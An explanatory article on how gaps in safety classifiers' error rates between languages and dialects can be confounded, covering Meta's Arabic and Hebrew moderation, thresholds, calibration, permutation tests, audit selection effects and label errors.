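# Confounded explanations of safety classifier errors and how to test the real cause

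## What does it mean to explain a safety classifier's errors, and how can the explanation be confounded?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a text, an image or an action for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Social networks run them on posts, and AI companies run them on requests to chatbots. A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model to check the requests another model receives or the answers it gives. A monitor checks an AI model's outputs, reasoning or internal states for signs of misconduct.

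All of these make mistakes, and the mistakes often affect one group of people more than another. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) note in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that classifiers have labelled African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, as offensive up to twice as often as other English. This is an example of a group gap, a difference in error rate between two groups of people or two varieties of language.

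Explaining a gap in a classifier's error rates, in the sense that matters for fixing it, means naming something that would change the gap if it were changed and everything else stayed the same. People usually start with a visible difference, such as the language, dialect or format of the text. That difference may meet this definition, or it may only be correlated with something that does, in which case the explanation is confounded.

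### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

During the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. That finding comes from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which Meta had commissioned to review its conduct and which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022. BSR gave no rates, because it judged Meta's internal data too weak for formal disclosure. Language is the visible difference here, and at least six explanations compete to account for the gap:

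- Arabic classifiers are probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common.
- The classifiers learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom lacked the language and the cultural knowledge to judge the posts, so the training data probably contained the reviewers' errors.
- Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect, in which case people made some of the mistakes and the classifier had no part in them.
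- Meta's rules forbid praise of designated terrorist organisations. Hamas governs Gaza, so everyday political talk there comes close to a forbidden subject in a way that Israeli political talk seldom does.
- Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and no working one in Hebrew. A language without a classifier cannot collect a classifier's false alarms.
- The two groups may have broken the rules at different rates, for which BSR had no data.

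BSR suggested the dialect and the choice of reviewers as possible root causes for Meta to investigate, and its evidence supported little more than that. The gap in wrongful removals between Arabic and Hebrew speakers could also partly reflect how much each group posted. BSR adjusted for the number of speakers of each language, so it compared wrongful removals per person. People who post more during a crisis will have more wrongful removals per person even if the chance of an error on each post is the same for everyone.

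A change of threshold can also cause errors, even when the classifier's scores stay the same. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the score at which it acted on offensive content in the region from 80% to 40%, and then to 25% for Palestinians, according to Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. A company spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that more of the Palestinian comments broke the rules. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* describes two posts wrongly removed under the lower threshold. One appeared to show the kidnapping of an Israeli woman, and the other the aftermath of a strike near a hospital in Gaza.

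### From text to flag

A text classifier first splits a message into small units and converts them into numbers. A neural network combines these numbers into one raw value for each kind of harm, such as threat or insult, and the sigmoid function converts each raw value into a score between 0 and 1. The system flags messages that score above a threshold and lets the rest pass.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives an example from an open filter for image-generation prompts, with a threshold of 0.5. A request for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard English. A rewrite in AAE scored 0.69, and the filter flagged it.

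The customer, rather than the vendor, often sets a classifier's threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of five commercial moderation services and describes how such services are usually used. The customer sends in a text, receives a list of scores, sets the threshold and decides whether to delete the text, hold it temporarily, add a warning label or send it to a human moderator. An unfair flag can therefore come from the vendor's model or the customer's settings.

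Two rates describe the errors at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Both depend on a gold label, the answer the tester treats as correct. Either rate alone can mislead. Sabadin and colleagues tested a keyword list on Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but the list's Hindi entries were in Devanagari. The list flagged none of the harmless messages, so its false positive rate was zero, but it also missed all of the hateful ones.

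AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, regardless of where the threshold is set. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On a collection of implicit hate speech, Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's Perspective service flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its AUC was 0.83, which means the scores separated the two kinds of text fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hate while producing more false positives. With an AUC near 0.5, moving the threshold would only have traded one kind of error for the other.

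A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the true frequency of harm, so that about 80 in 100 of the messages that score 0.8 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that nine guard models, tested on 12 benchmarks, tended to be overconfident. For gaps between groups, the relevant measure is calibration within each group, because a classifier can be right on average while its scores are too high for one language and too low for another.

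Sabadin and colleagues found this problem when they tested an open toxicity classifier in eleven languages. The typical score of a harmless message was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 41.9% of harmless messages in French and 57.8% in Portuguese, and it missed 54.3% of implicit hate in French and 24.6% in Portuguese. Its AUC was poor in both languages but slightly higher in Portuguese (0.62 against 0.53), so looking only at false positives would wrongly suggest that it performs worse in Portuguese. The test messages were not translations of one another, so some of the difference may come from how people wrote them.

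### Confounders, mediators and selection

A small diagram helps separate the possible causes. It has six boxes: group, subject, wording, label, score and flag. An arrow runs from group to wording because people write in their own language or dialect, and another runs from group to subject because communities write about different things. Subject also points to wording, since a message about malware will contain words like "exploit". Wording points to score because the classifier receives only the text. Score points to flag, and the threshold is marked on that arrow.

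Annotators labelled old messages based on the wording, the subject and sometimes a guess about the writer. Training then used those labels to produce the rule that converts new wording into a score. So there is also a causal arrow from label to score, but it runs from the labels of past messages to the scores of new ones.

A mediator is a factor through which a cause produces its effect. If the suspected cause is membership of a group, topic is a mediator, because belonging to the group leads people to write about certain topics, which raises the score. A confounder is a factor that influences both the suspected cause and the error, which makes the two correlated. Suppose a bilingual engineer discusses malware in English and dinner plans in Spanish. Topic influences both her choice of language and the chance of a flag, so comparing her English and Spanish messages would make it seem that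 writing in English causes flags, even if the classifier treated the two languages identically.

Whether to control for subject depends on the question. When one asks whether the classifier penalises a language, subject is a confounder, and one should hold it fixed. When one asks how much of a burden the classifier places on a community, one should not, because subject is then a mediator and holding it fixed would subtract part of the burden.

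The subject of a request is a plausible cause of errors because some classifiers target particular subjects by design. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its current Fable models to catch subjects such as offensive cybersecurity and pass those requests to a less capable model. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knew its launch settings would produce many false positives for legitimate biology users, and that it accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. If biologists make up a larger share of users in one country or language community, that group will have a higher false positive rate, and its biologists will be blocked, even if the classifier isn't sensitive to language.

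The way cases enter the data can create a selection effect. BSR noted that the penalties from wrongful removals stayed in place for users who never appealed. An analyst who measures errors by counting successful appeals will miss those users. If one group distrusts the appeals process and doesn't use it, the errors against that group will go uncounted, so it will appear well treated.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for any misleading feature that a model relies on, and recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning, a common cause. The misleading feature is better called a spurious attribute, which correlates with the label in the data but does not make a case harmful.

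### Two invented examples

The arithmetic of mixed subjects is simple but easy to get wrong. The numbers in the table are invented, and all the messages counted in it are harmless.

| Invented case | Language | General messages | Security messages | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same treatment, different subjects | A | 900, flagged at 1% | 100, flagged at 20% | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |
| | B | 600, flagged at 1% | 400, flagged at 20% | 86 of 1,000 (8.6%) |
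| Different treatment, equal totals | A | 500, flagged at 1% | 500, flagged at 11% | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) |
| | B | 900, flagged at 4% | 100, flagged at 24% | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) |

A group's total false positive rate is the average of its rates on each subject, weighted by how much it writes about each. In the upper half of the table, the classifier flags 1% of general messages and 20% of security messages in both groups, so language has no effect. B's total is still about three times A's because 40% of B's messages concern security, compared with 10% of A's. An auditor who saw only the totals would wrongly attribute the difference of 5.7 percentage points to language.

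The lower half is more worrying because both languages total 6.0%, which gives no one a reason to look further. Yet the classifier flags B's general messages four times as often as A's, and B's security messages more than twice as often. The classifier does penalize B, but the totals hide this because few of B's messages are about security, the subject that draws more flags. If B had even fewer security messages, say 50 alongside 950 general ones, its total would fall to 5.0%, and B would seem better treated than A despite being flagged more often on each subject. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

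The penalty on B has no single size, because it depends on whose mix of subjects is used for the comparison. If B's writers had A's mix, the classifier would flag 14.0% of their messages and 6.0% of A's, a gap of eight percentage points. If A's writers had B's mix, it would flag 2.0% of their messages and 6.0% of B's, a gap of four points. Both calculations are correct, so an audit that reports an "adjusted" gap should state whose mix it used.

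Splitting the messages by subject is also only as reliable as the categories. "Security" might mean password resets in language A and working exploits in language B, both written for honest purposes. The classifier could then flag B's security messages more often because of this difference in subject, and the apparent penalty on language would again be an artefact. Hartmann and colleagues note more generally that interpreting a gap between groups as bias assumes that the gold labels are valid and that the cases in every group come from the same underlying distribution. If one group's data contain more borderline cases, its error rates rise even if the classifier isn't biased against that group.

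### What moves the score, and why the classifier learned it

When people explain a classifier's errors, they often merge two questions that require different evidence: which feature of the input changes the score, and why the classifier came to respond to that feature.

We can test whether a feature affects the score using only the trained classifier, by changing that feature, keeping the rest of the message the same, and comparing the scores. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) did this with toxic-bert, an open toxicity classifier, and a sentence about a man pointing a gun at a woman. The sentence scored 0.68 when the man was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim, so the religious word affects the score for this sentence. A threshold of 0.70 would flag only the version about the Muslim man.

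The two scores don't show how the word acquired its weight during training. Abusive comments in the training data may have mentioned Muslims more often than Christians, or annotators may have judged similar comments more harshly when they mentioned Muslims. Either could produce the same 0.68 and 0.90. Distinguishing between them requires examining the labels, or changing the data and retraining the model.

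The most common account of how classifiers acquire such habits is shortcut learning. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a model trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so the model can score well in training by relying on the background, but it then fails on a landbird photographed at a lake. The older name for this is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but had learned to watch the questioner's face.

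The survey distinguishes two sources of misleading correlations. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how the data was sampled, for instance if every waterbird photograph happens to carry a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. Both kinds can affect a safety classifier. Abusive posts may often mention a religion everywhere online, or only in the data that one research team collected.

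Models take shortcuts because ordinary training provides examples and labels but not the reasons for the labels. Training tends to favor whichever feature is easier to learn, and it favors a spurious feature more strongly when the relevant one is noisier. This fits harmful speech fairly well, because intent and context are hard to extract from a short message, while a slur, a dialect spelling or a non-Latin script is easy to detect.

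Shortcut learning does not explain every error. If annotators marked harmless AAE messages as offensive, a classifier that flags such messages has correctly learned to reproduce its gold labels, and the mistake is in the labels.

BSR's remarks on Palestinian Arabic show how the two questions are related. BSR says the classifiers probably err more on this dialect, which is a claim about the input. It offers two possible explanations for how this came about, the rarity of the dialect and errors by the reviewers whose decisions became training data. These need different fixes. More examples of the dialect would help with rarity, but if the same reviewers labelled them, the new data would only add more of their errors.

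Ghimire also compared 10,000 tweets in AAE with 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others. He attributes the difference to the scarcity of AAE in the training data, which he says led the model to associate unusual language with abuse. His evidence does not establish this, because he did not examine the training data or retrain the model. He also treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, though he acknowledges that some may not have been.

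The tweets came from different people writing about different things, so the comparison does not establish that dialect affects the score. Half of the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05, so a minority with high scores produced most of the difference. Particular words in some of the tweets would explain that pattern at least as well as an unfamiliar dialect in all of them. A dialect's scarcity does not by itself predict a higher score either, since the image-prompt filter that Kim and colleagues tested flagged harmless prompts in Jamaican English less often than the same prompts in standard English.

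### What a wrong diagnosis costs

In the upper half of the invented table, language has no effect. An engineer who sees overall rates of 8.6% for B and 2.9% for A and blames language might raise the threshold for B until the totals match. If that cut both of B's rates in the same proportion, the classifier would flag 6.7% of B's security messages and 20% of A's. This would create a language penalty against A where there was none. It would probably also let through more of the harmful messages in B, which tend to reach people who read B. Sabadin and colleagues make the general point that lowering sensitivity to spare a dialect's speakers from false positives also reduces their protection.

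*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports a fix that did not remove most of the error. The classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors. The researchers had no gold labels for these tweets and assumed that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. One remedy treated dialect as a spurious attribute and used a training method designed to discourage the model from relying on it. Afterwards, the rates were 12.6% and 7.5%, respectively.

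The team then relabeled 954 AAE training tweets from toxic to harmless when a machine-generated version in white-aligned English no longer counted as toxic. A classifier trained on the corrected data flagged 10.6% and 6.9%. This narrowed the gap from 5.4 points to 3.7, more than any other method did, but over two thirds of it remained. A team that had accepted the shortcut explanation without looking further would have released a "debiased" classifier with nearly the original gap.

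Errors can also shift to people who had no part in the original problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new safeguard classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Stricter protection against misuse therefore disrupts the work of programmers who have no interest in attacking anything. An audit that groups users by language or nationality might miss them, because they have a type of work in common.

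Meta acted on the explanation about reviewers. Since November 2024, a new system has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect, and Meta (2025) wrote that it expects this to reduce errors. The change could also improve the classifier if the moderators' better decisions become training labels. It would do little about errors caused by the rules on designated organisations or by a lowered threshold. Meta published no error rates from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell which causes it has removed.

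## Is there a real gap between groups to explain?

An audit that compares error rates across groups will almost always find a difference, even if the classifier treats everyone alike. Part of the difference is chance, because each rate comes from a limited number of cases. Another part can come from how those cases were selected for the audit. Both are worth ruling out before looking for a cause.

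### Someone always comes last

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless messages in each of ten languages, and an auditor tests 100 harmless messages per language. The standard error of each measured rate is three percentage points, so some languages will measure near 7% and others near 13%, with one or two further out. If the auditor reports the gap between the highest and lowest rates, they are selecting the two most extreme of ten results that differ only by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this situation 20,000 times and found an average gap of 9.2 points.

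The figure follows from the bell curve, where the highest and lowest of ten random draws are about 3.08 standard errors apart on average, or 9.2 points here. The expected gap is 3.4 points with two languages and 11.1 with twenty, so adding languages to an audit makes its headline gap larger. Adding messages reduces the gap only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Quadrupling the messages to 400 per language still leaves an expected gap of 4.6 points.

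Auditors usually express uncertainty with a bootstrap interval. They resample each language's results with replacement, recompute the gap, repeat this many times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps. This works well for a single error rate but badly for the best-minus-worst gap. A maximum minus a minimum can't be negative, so the interval can't extend below zero even when the true gap is zero. Resampling also adds to the noise already in the data, which pushes the languages' error rates further apart. In simulations with ten languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that the 95% interval never contained a true gap of zero and contained a true gap of 10 points only 64–76% of the time.

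A permutation test avoids the problem by calculating how large a gap chance alone would produce. The auditor pools the results from all languages, randomly reassigns them so that each language keeps its original number of results, and computes the gap. The average gap over several thousand shuffles is the gap to expect if the classifier served all languages equally well. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the one in the real data. If many test messages come from one template or one author, the auditor has to shuffle them as a block, because variations on the same sentence are not independent evidence. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) applied the same idea to men and women and repeated the test at each threshold setting.

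The number of cases needed depends on the size of the shortfall to be detected. At a normal error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per variety give an 80% chance of detecting a single variety whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point shortfall takes about 800 per variety. These numbers barely change between five and twenty varieties, but each error direction needs its own set of cases. An audit of both error directions in eleven languages would need 4,400 labelled cases to find 10-point shortfalls and 17,600 to find 5-point ones, and more if the cases come in clusters.

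Some groups are too small for any test to show a gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for a group of a given size, the smallest share of bad outcomes that would count as evidence of one. For example, if a classifier flags half of all messages and an auditor has only four from one group, all four would be flagged by chance one time in sixteen.

A large platform has the reverse problem. With ten million decisions, even a difference of a tenth of a point is statistically detectable. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a gap exceeds a stated tolerance, rather than whether it is exactly zero. No test can determine what tolerance is acceptable, because that is a judgement about harm.

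### Correcting the estimate

The best-minus-worst gap uses only two groups and ignores the rest. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined it along with five other common summaries of disparity, and found that all six overstate the true differences on average. They recommend the variance of the error rates across groups, because its overstatement has a simple formula:

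expected observed variance = true variance + average of σₖ²

Here σₖ is the standard error of group k's rate. In the example with ten languages, each σₖ is 0.03, so the observed variance will average 0.0009 when the true variance is zero. To correct for this, the auditor estimates each σₖ² as Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ, where Yₖ is the group's measured rate and nₖ is its number of cases, and subtracts the average of these estimates from the observed variance. If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero.

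A bootstrap interval around this corrected estimate needs a further correction. A resampled rate contains noise from both the original sample and the resampling, so its variance is about twice as large. The "double-corrected" estimate therefore subtracts the average of 2Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*)/nₖ − Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*)/nₖ², where Yₖ* is the resampled rate.

Lum and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated groups of about 50 people, with a model that was 80% accurate for every group. Over 1,000 runs, the 95% intervals from the uncorrected and singly corrected estimates never contained the true value, zero, while the double-corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. When the groups did differ, the double-corrected intervals contained the true value in 93–95% of runs, compared with 60–68% for the single correction and 10–15% for no correction.

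They also trained a model on US census records to predict who earned over $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the share of high earners the model identified differed clearly between racial groups and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test data, and the oldest age group 0.1%. The model may still be less accurate for some of these groups, but the test data included too few of their members to tell.

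### Five systems in eleven languages

The October 2026 study by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston applies the permutation test to real classifiers. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq AB, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston advises it. The paper argues that existing systems judge harm by a message's wording when they should judge what the message does, and Tuteliq works on this second approach. The study tests no Tuteliq product, and its code and outputs are public.

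The test messages come from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, public collections of short sentences that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. For each language, the researchers took 882–973 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. They also took 138–145 sentences of implicit hate, which contain no slur, profanity or open insult. Because the harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, the false positive rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary messages.

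The five systems were a keyword list, an open toxicity classifier, two sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained on seventeen languages including all eleven in the test. The guard models classified every implicit-hate sentence and, in most languages, a sample of about 418 harmless ones. They were built to check requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but here they received hate-speech examples as if a user had typed them. Their overall error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well they do their intended job, but this mismatch is less of a reason to dismiss the differences between languages.

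Each range in the table runs from the best language to the worst. The figures in brackets are the gap in percentage points and the gap expected by chance under the permutation test.

| System | Harmless flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0–52.7% (52.7; chance 8.5) | 54.3–100% (45.7; chance 19.7) | 0.43–0.53 |
| Toxicity classifier | 39.1–61.8% (22.6; chance 10.1) | 18.6–54.3% (35.7; chance 23.3) | 0.52–0.64 |
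| Qwen3Guard, small | 22.7–49.9% (9.9 without Hindi; chance 11.6) | 15.0–72.1% (57.1; chance 22.7) | 0.54–0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 19.9–31.1% (11.2; chance 11.6) | 8.6–77.1% (68.6; chance 23.5) | 0.54–0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 56.7–69.0% (12.3; chance 12.6) | 0.7–40.0% (39.3; chance 12.7) | 0.54–0.87 |

The keyword list gives no scores, so its last column shows balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless cases.

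The gaps expected from chance are large because the sentences come from templates. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so the gap expected from chance is about 1.7 times what it would be if the sentences were independent. Even so, every system's gap in missed hate is larger than expected from chance, although the evidence is weakest for the toxicity classifier (p = 0.03). The two larger guard models' gaps in false positives are no larger than expected from chance, so there is no difference between languages to explain there.

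The last point weakens one of the paper's main findings, that PolyGuard does worst on Arabic for both kinds of error when romanised Hindi is excluded. It flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic sentences, the highest rate of any language, and missed 15.9% of implicit hate, almost three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. The difference in misses holds up without Hindi, with a gap of 15.1 points against 8.4 expected by chance (p = 0.003). But about half of the shuffles produced a spread in false positives as wide as PolyGuard's, so Arabic's higher false positive rate may be due to chance.

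To find out how hard the sentences were, the researchers compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases. This favours the systems somewhat, since AUC measures how well a system ranks all the cases, while a person's score depends on a single yes-or-no decision per case. The native speakers scored between 0.70 and 0.99, depending on the language. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably lower than the native speakers.

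Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where annotators had called 55% of the sentences labeled harmless hateful, so the gold labels are in dispute. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. The English standard was unusually high because the English collection kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed with the gold label, but the result holds without English, since 46 of the remaining 50 combinations still fell short.

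The larger guard models did little better than the small Qwen3Guard in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Averaged over the other nine languages, AUC rose from 0.65 for the small model to 0.81 for both larger ones. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 on these sentences, so the text was readable. PolyGuard's developers had included both languages in its training, so absence from the training data can't explain its result.

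These numbers are limited because the sentences are synthetic and each system was tested in only one version, at one main setting. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the learned systems may have seen some of it in training. A permutation test shows that a difference is too large to be due to chance, but not whether the classifier or harder sentences in some languages caused it.

### Thresholds and ranking

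A classifier's error rates can differ between languages for two reasons, which need different fixes. Its scores may be higher overall in one language, so a fixed threshold flags more messages in that language. Or it may be worse at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones in one language, and no choice of threshold can fix that.

If a classifier scores all of a language's messages too high, it flags more of the harmless ones and misses less of the hate. Languages with more false positives would then tend to have fewer misses. The toxicity classifier shows this pattern, with a correlation of −0.73 between the two rates across the eleven languages, which is a first clue that its scores are shifted in some languages. French and Portuguese, whose typical scores are far apart, both fit the pattern.

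The gap between French and Portuguese comes mostly from the threshold, so setting a separate threshold for each language would shrink it. Performance would then be similar in the two languages but still poor, because the classifier ranks examples badly, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.64 everywhere.

The large Qwen3Guard barely separates hateful sentences from harmless ones in romanised Hindi, where its AUC is 0.54 (compared with 0.84 in English) and it missed 77.1% of implicit hate. A lower threshold for Hindi would catch more of the hate, but it would flag harmless sentences at nearly the same rate as hateful ones.

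*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) shows how to distinguish the faults without choosing a threshold. It computes one AUC using only the group's messages, and another that compares the group's harmless messages with everyone else's harmful ones. If the first is low, the classifier ranks the group's messages poorly. If the first is high but the second is low, the classifier ranks the group's messages well but scores them too high.

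Misplaced thresholds are common outside moderation too. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studied systems that act on a model's answer only when its confidence is high enough. Keeping errors within 5% required a threshold of 0.52 in English, and from 0.44 to 0.94 across the languages tested. A shifted scale can also mislead people who use the scores for research. According to *Toxic Bias* (2023), Google's Perspective service overestimates the toxicity of German text, and at least one earlier study used it to conclude that German Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy were more toxic than English ones.

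*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) measured two drawbacks of separate thresholds for models that make multilingual decisions. With 50 labelled examples per language to set the threshold, accuracy on the answers the models kept was 93.7%, against a target of 95%. It took 500 examples to reach 94.9%. The models also had to withhold more answers, keeping 85% in English but 73% across languages and 60% in Tamil, because their confidence was worse at identifying their own mistakes. A threshold can hold the error rate steady even when confidence ranks answers poorly, but the system then leaves more cases unhandled.

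Looking only at false positives can completely hide a ranking fault, in guard models as well as keyword lists. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more implicit hate there than anywhere else. A system that fails to recognise what a text says tends not to flag it, which looks like leniency if only false positives are counted. The script doesn't stop every system from detecting hate, since the toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the Hindi hate, but that classifier also flagged 57.7% of the harmless sentences.

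### Who gets into the audit

The calculations so far assume that the test cases represent the messages the auditor cares about. But audits of live platforms often start from appeals, complaints or flagged posts, which people and classifiers have already selected.

The Oversight Board reviews appeals against Meta's content decisions. Its *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021* show that about 46% of appeals came from the United States and Canada and 2% from Sub-Saharan Africa. The Board wrote that it had reason to believe users in Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East had more problems with Facebook. In 2024, the United States and Canada accounted for 33% of appeals and Sub-Saharan Africa for 3%, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

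When errors are counted from successful appeals, the group with more wrongful removals can even appear to have fewer. Suppose a platform removes 20,000 posts from each of two groups, and 1,000 of the removals in group A and 2,000 in group B are wrong. If users successfully appeal half of the wrongful removals in A but only a tenth of those in B, the platform's records will show 500 errors against A and 200 against B.

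Successful appeals can still establish a minimum number of wrongful removals, because each one is a removal that the platform itself admits was wrong. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper written at Meta, makes this argument with an example. A platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrongful, but reverses 47,000 out of a million on appeal. It has broken its promise however unrepresentative the appellants are, unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves mistaken or made for other reasons, such as goodwill.

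However, a minimum cannot be used to compare groups, because each group's true number may be far above its minimum, and by a different amount. Agarwal and colleagues state that their method cannot evaluate discrimination and that it gives less protection to groups that appeal less often.

Complaints about posts that stayed up are selective as well. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) showed people identical comments and found that Asian participants asked for removal with a probability of 0.39, Black participants 0.35 and Hispanic participants 0.33. Counting complaints in an audit would make these differences in willingness to complain look like differences in how much harm the classifier missed.

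In a more recent example, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the decisions where it saw the content (*Transparency Report*, 2026). That rate covers only cases that someone chose to dispute, on a form available in seven languages. In another 7,378 cases, the platform supplied no content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those as platform errors would raise the rate to 88%.

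Auditors who check mainly what the classifier flagged get distorted results, a problem medical researchers call verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 500 patients are screened for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan seems to detect 91% of cancers (50 of 55) and to clear just 58% of healthy people (35 of 60).

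If the patients without a biopsy resemble those with the same scan result who had one, there were about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. The scan then detects 57% of cancers and clears 91% of healthy people, nearly the reverse of the first answer. The correction is fragile because it multiplies 5 observed cases by ten. If chance had produced 3 cases instead, the estimated detection rate would be 69%.

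On a platform, human reviewers confirm whether the classifier was right, as a biopsy does for a medical test. If they check most flagged posts and few unflagged ones, the platform will overstate the share of harmful posts it catches. If they also check unflagged posts less often in one language, that language will seem to have fewer misses.

Outsiders can rarely correct for this using published figures. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' reports for late 2025 and found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. Facebook reported that 96% of its automated removals were correct and that the system caught 52% of what it should have removed.

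Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law also leaves "accuracy" undefined. A platform may calculate it from the share of decisions that users failed to overturn, and then granting fewer complaints would improve the figure.

A sounder audit draws random samples of flagged and unflagged messages from each group, has people label them without seeing the classifier's decision, and weights the results to match the real proportions. Most unflagged messages are harmless, so reviewers may check many before they find a miss, and finding none doesn't show that there are none. By a standard rule of thumb, if n checked records contain no errors, the true error rate could still be up to about 3/n. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses that upper limit instead of zero when deciding which records to check next, because otherwise the groups with the least evidence would get no further checks. If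 reviewers found no harm in 100 unflagged messages in one language, the limit would be 3%, or up to 30,000 harmful messages per million that the classifier let through.

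## Are the classifier's decisions wrong, or the labels?

An auditor who relies on a wrong gold label can count a correct decision as an error. The auditor also counts an error as a success when the classifier and the annotator make the same mistake about a message. When labelling mistakes fall mostly on one group, they can create a false appearance of a gap between groups or hide a real one.

Suppose groups A and B each write 100 harmful messages and 900 harmless ones. Annotators label all of A's messages correctly, but they mark 10% of B's harmless messages as harmful. One classifier learns to reproduce the annotators' labels perfectly. Another classifies every message correctly.

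| Invented classifier | Measured against | Group A: harmless flagged, harmful missed | Group B: harmless flagged, harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | Their labels | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| | The truth | 0%, 0% | 10%, 0% |
| Always right | Their labels | 0%, 0% | 0%, 47% |
| | The truth | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The copying classifier looks perfect for both groups when scored against the labels, but it wrongly flags 90 of B's harmless messages and none of A's. The accurate classifier, scored the same way, appears to miss 90 of the 190 B messages labeled harmful. An engineer who believed that result might retrain on the labels, which would replace the fair classifier with the unfair one.

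Real classifiers fall somewhere between these two. If annotators err only by calling harmless messages harmful, the measured miss rate is

(H·m + W·(1 − f)) / (H + W)

where H is the number of truly harmful messages, m is the share of them the classifier misses, W is the number of harmless messages labelled harmful, and f is the share of those that the classifier flags. A classifier that has learned the annotators' mistake has an f near 1 and looks good. For one that hasn't, f is near 0, and the audit counts almost every mislabelled message as a miss.

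### Tweets in African American English

The finding that classifiers label AAE as offensive up to twice as often as other English comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They suspected that the labels were the cause, and examined two collections of tweets widely used to train classifiers. For the first, researchers had searched Twitter for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, and paid online workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second held about 100,000 tweets, which workers had labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

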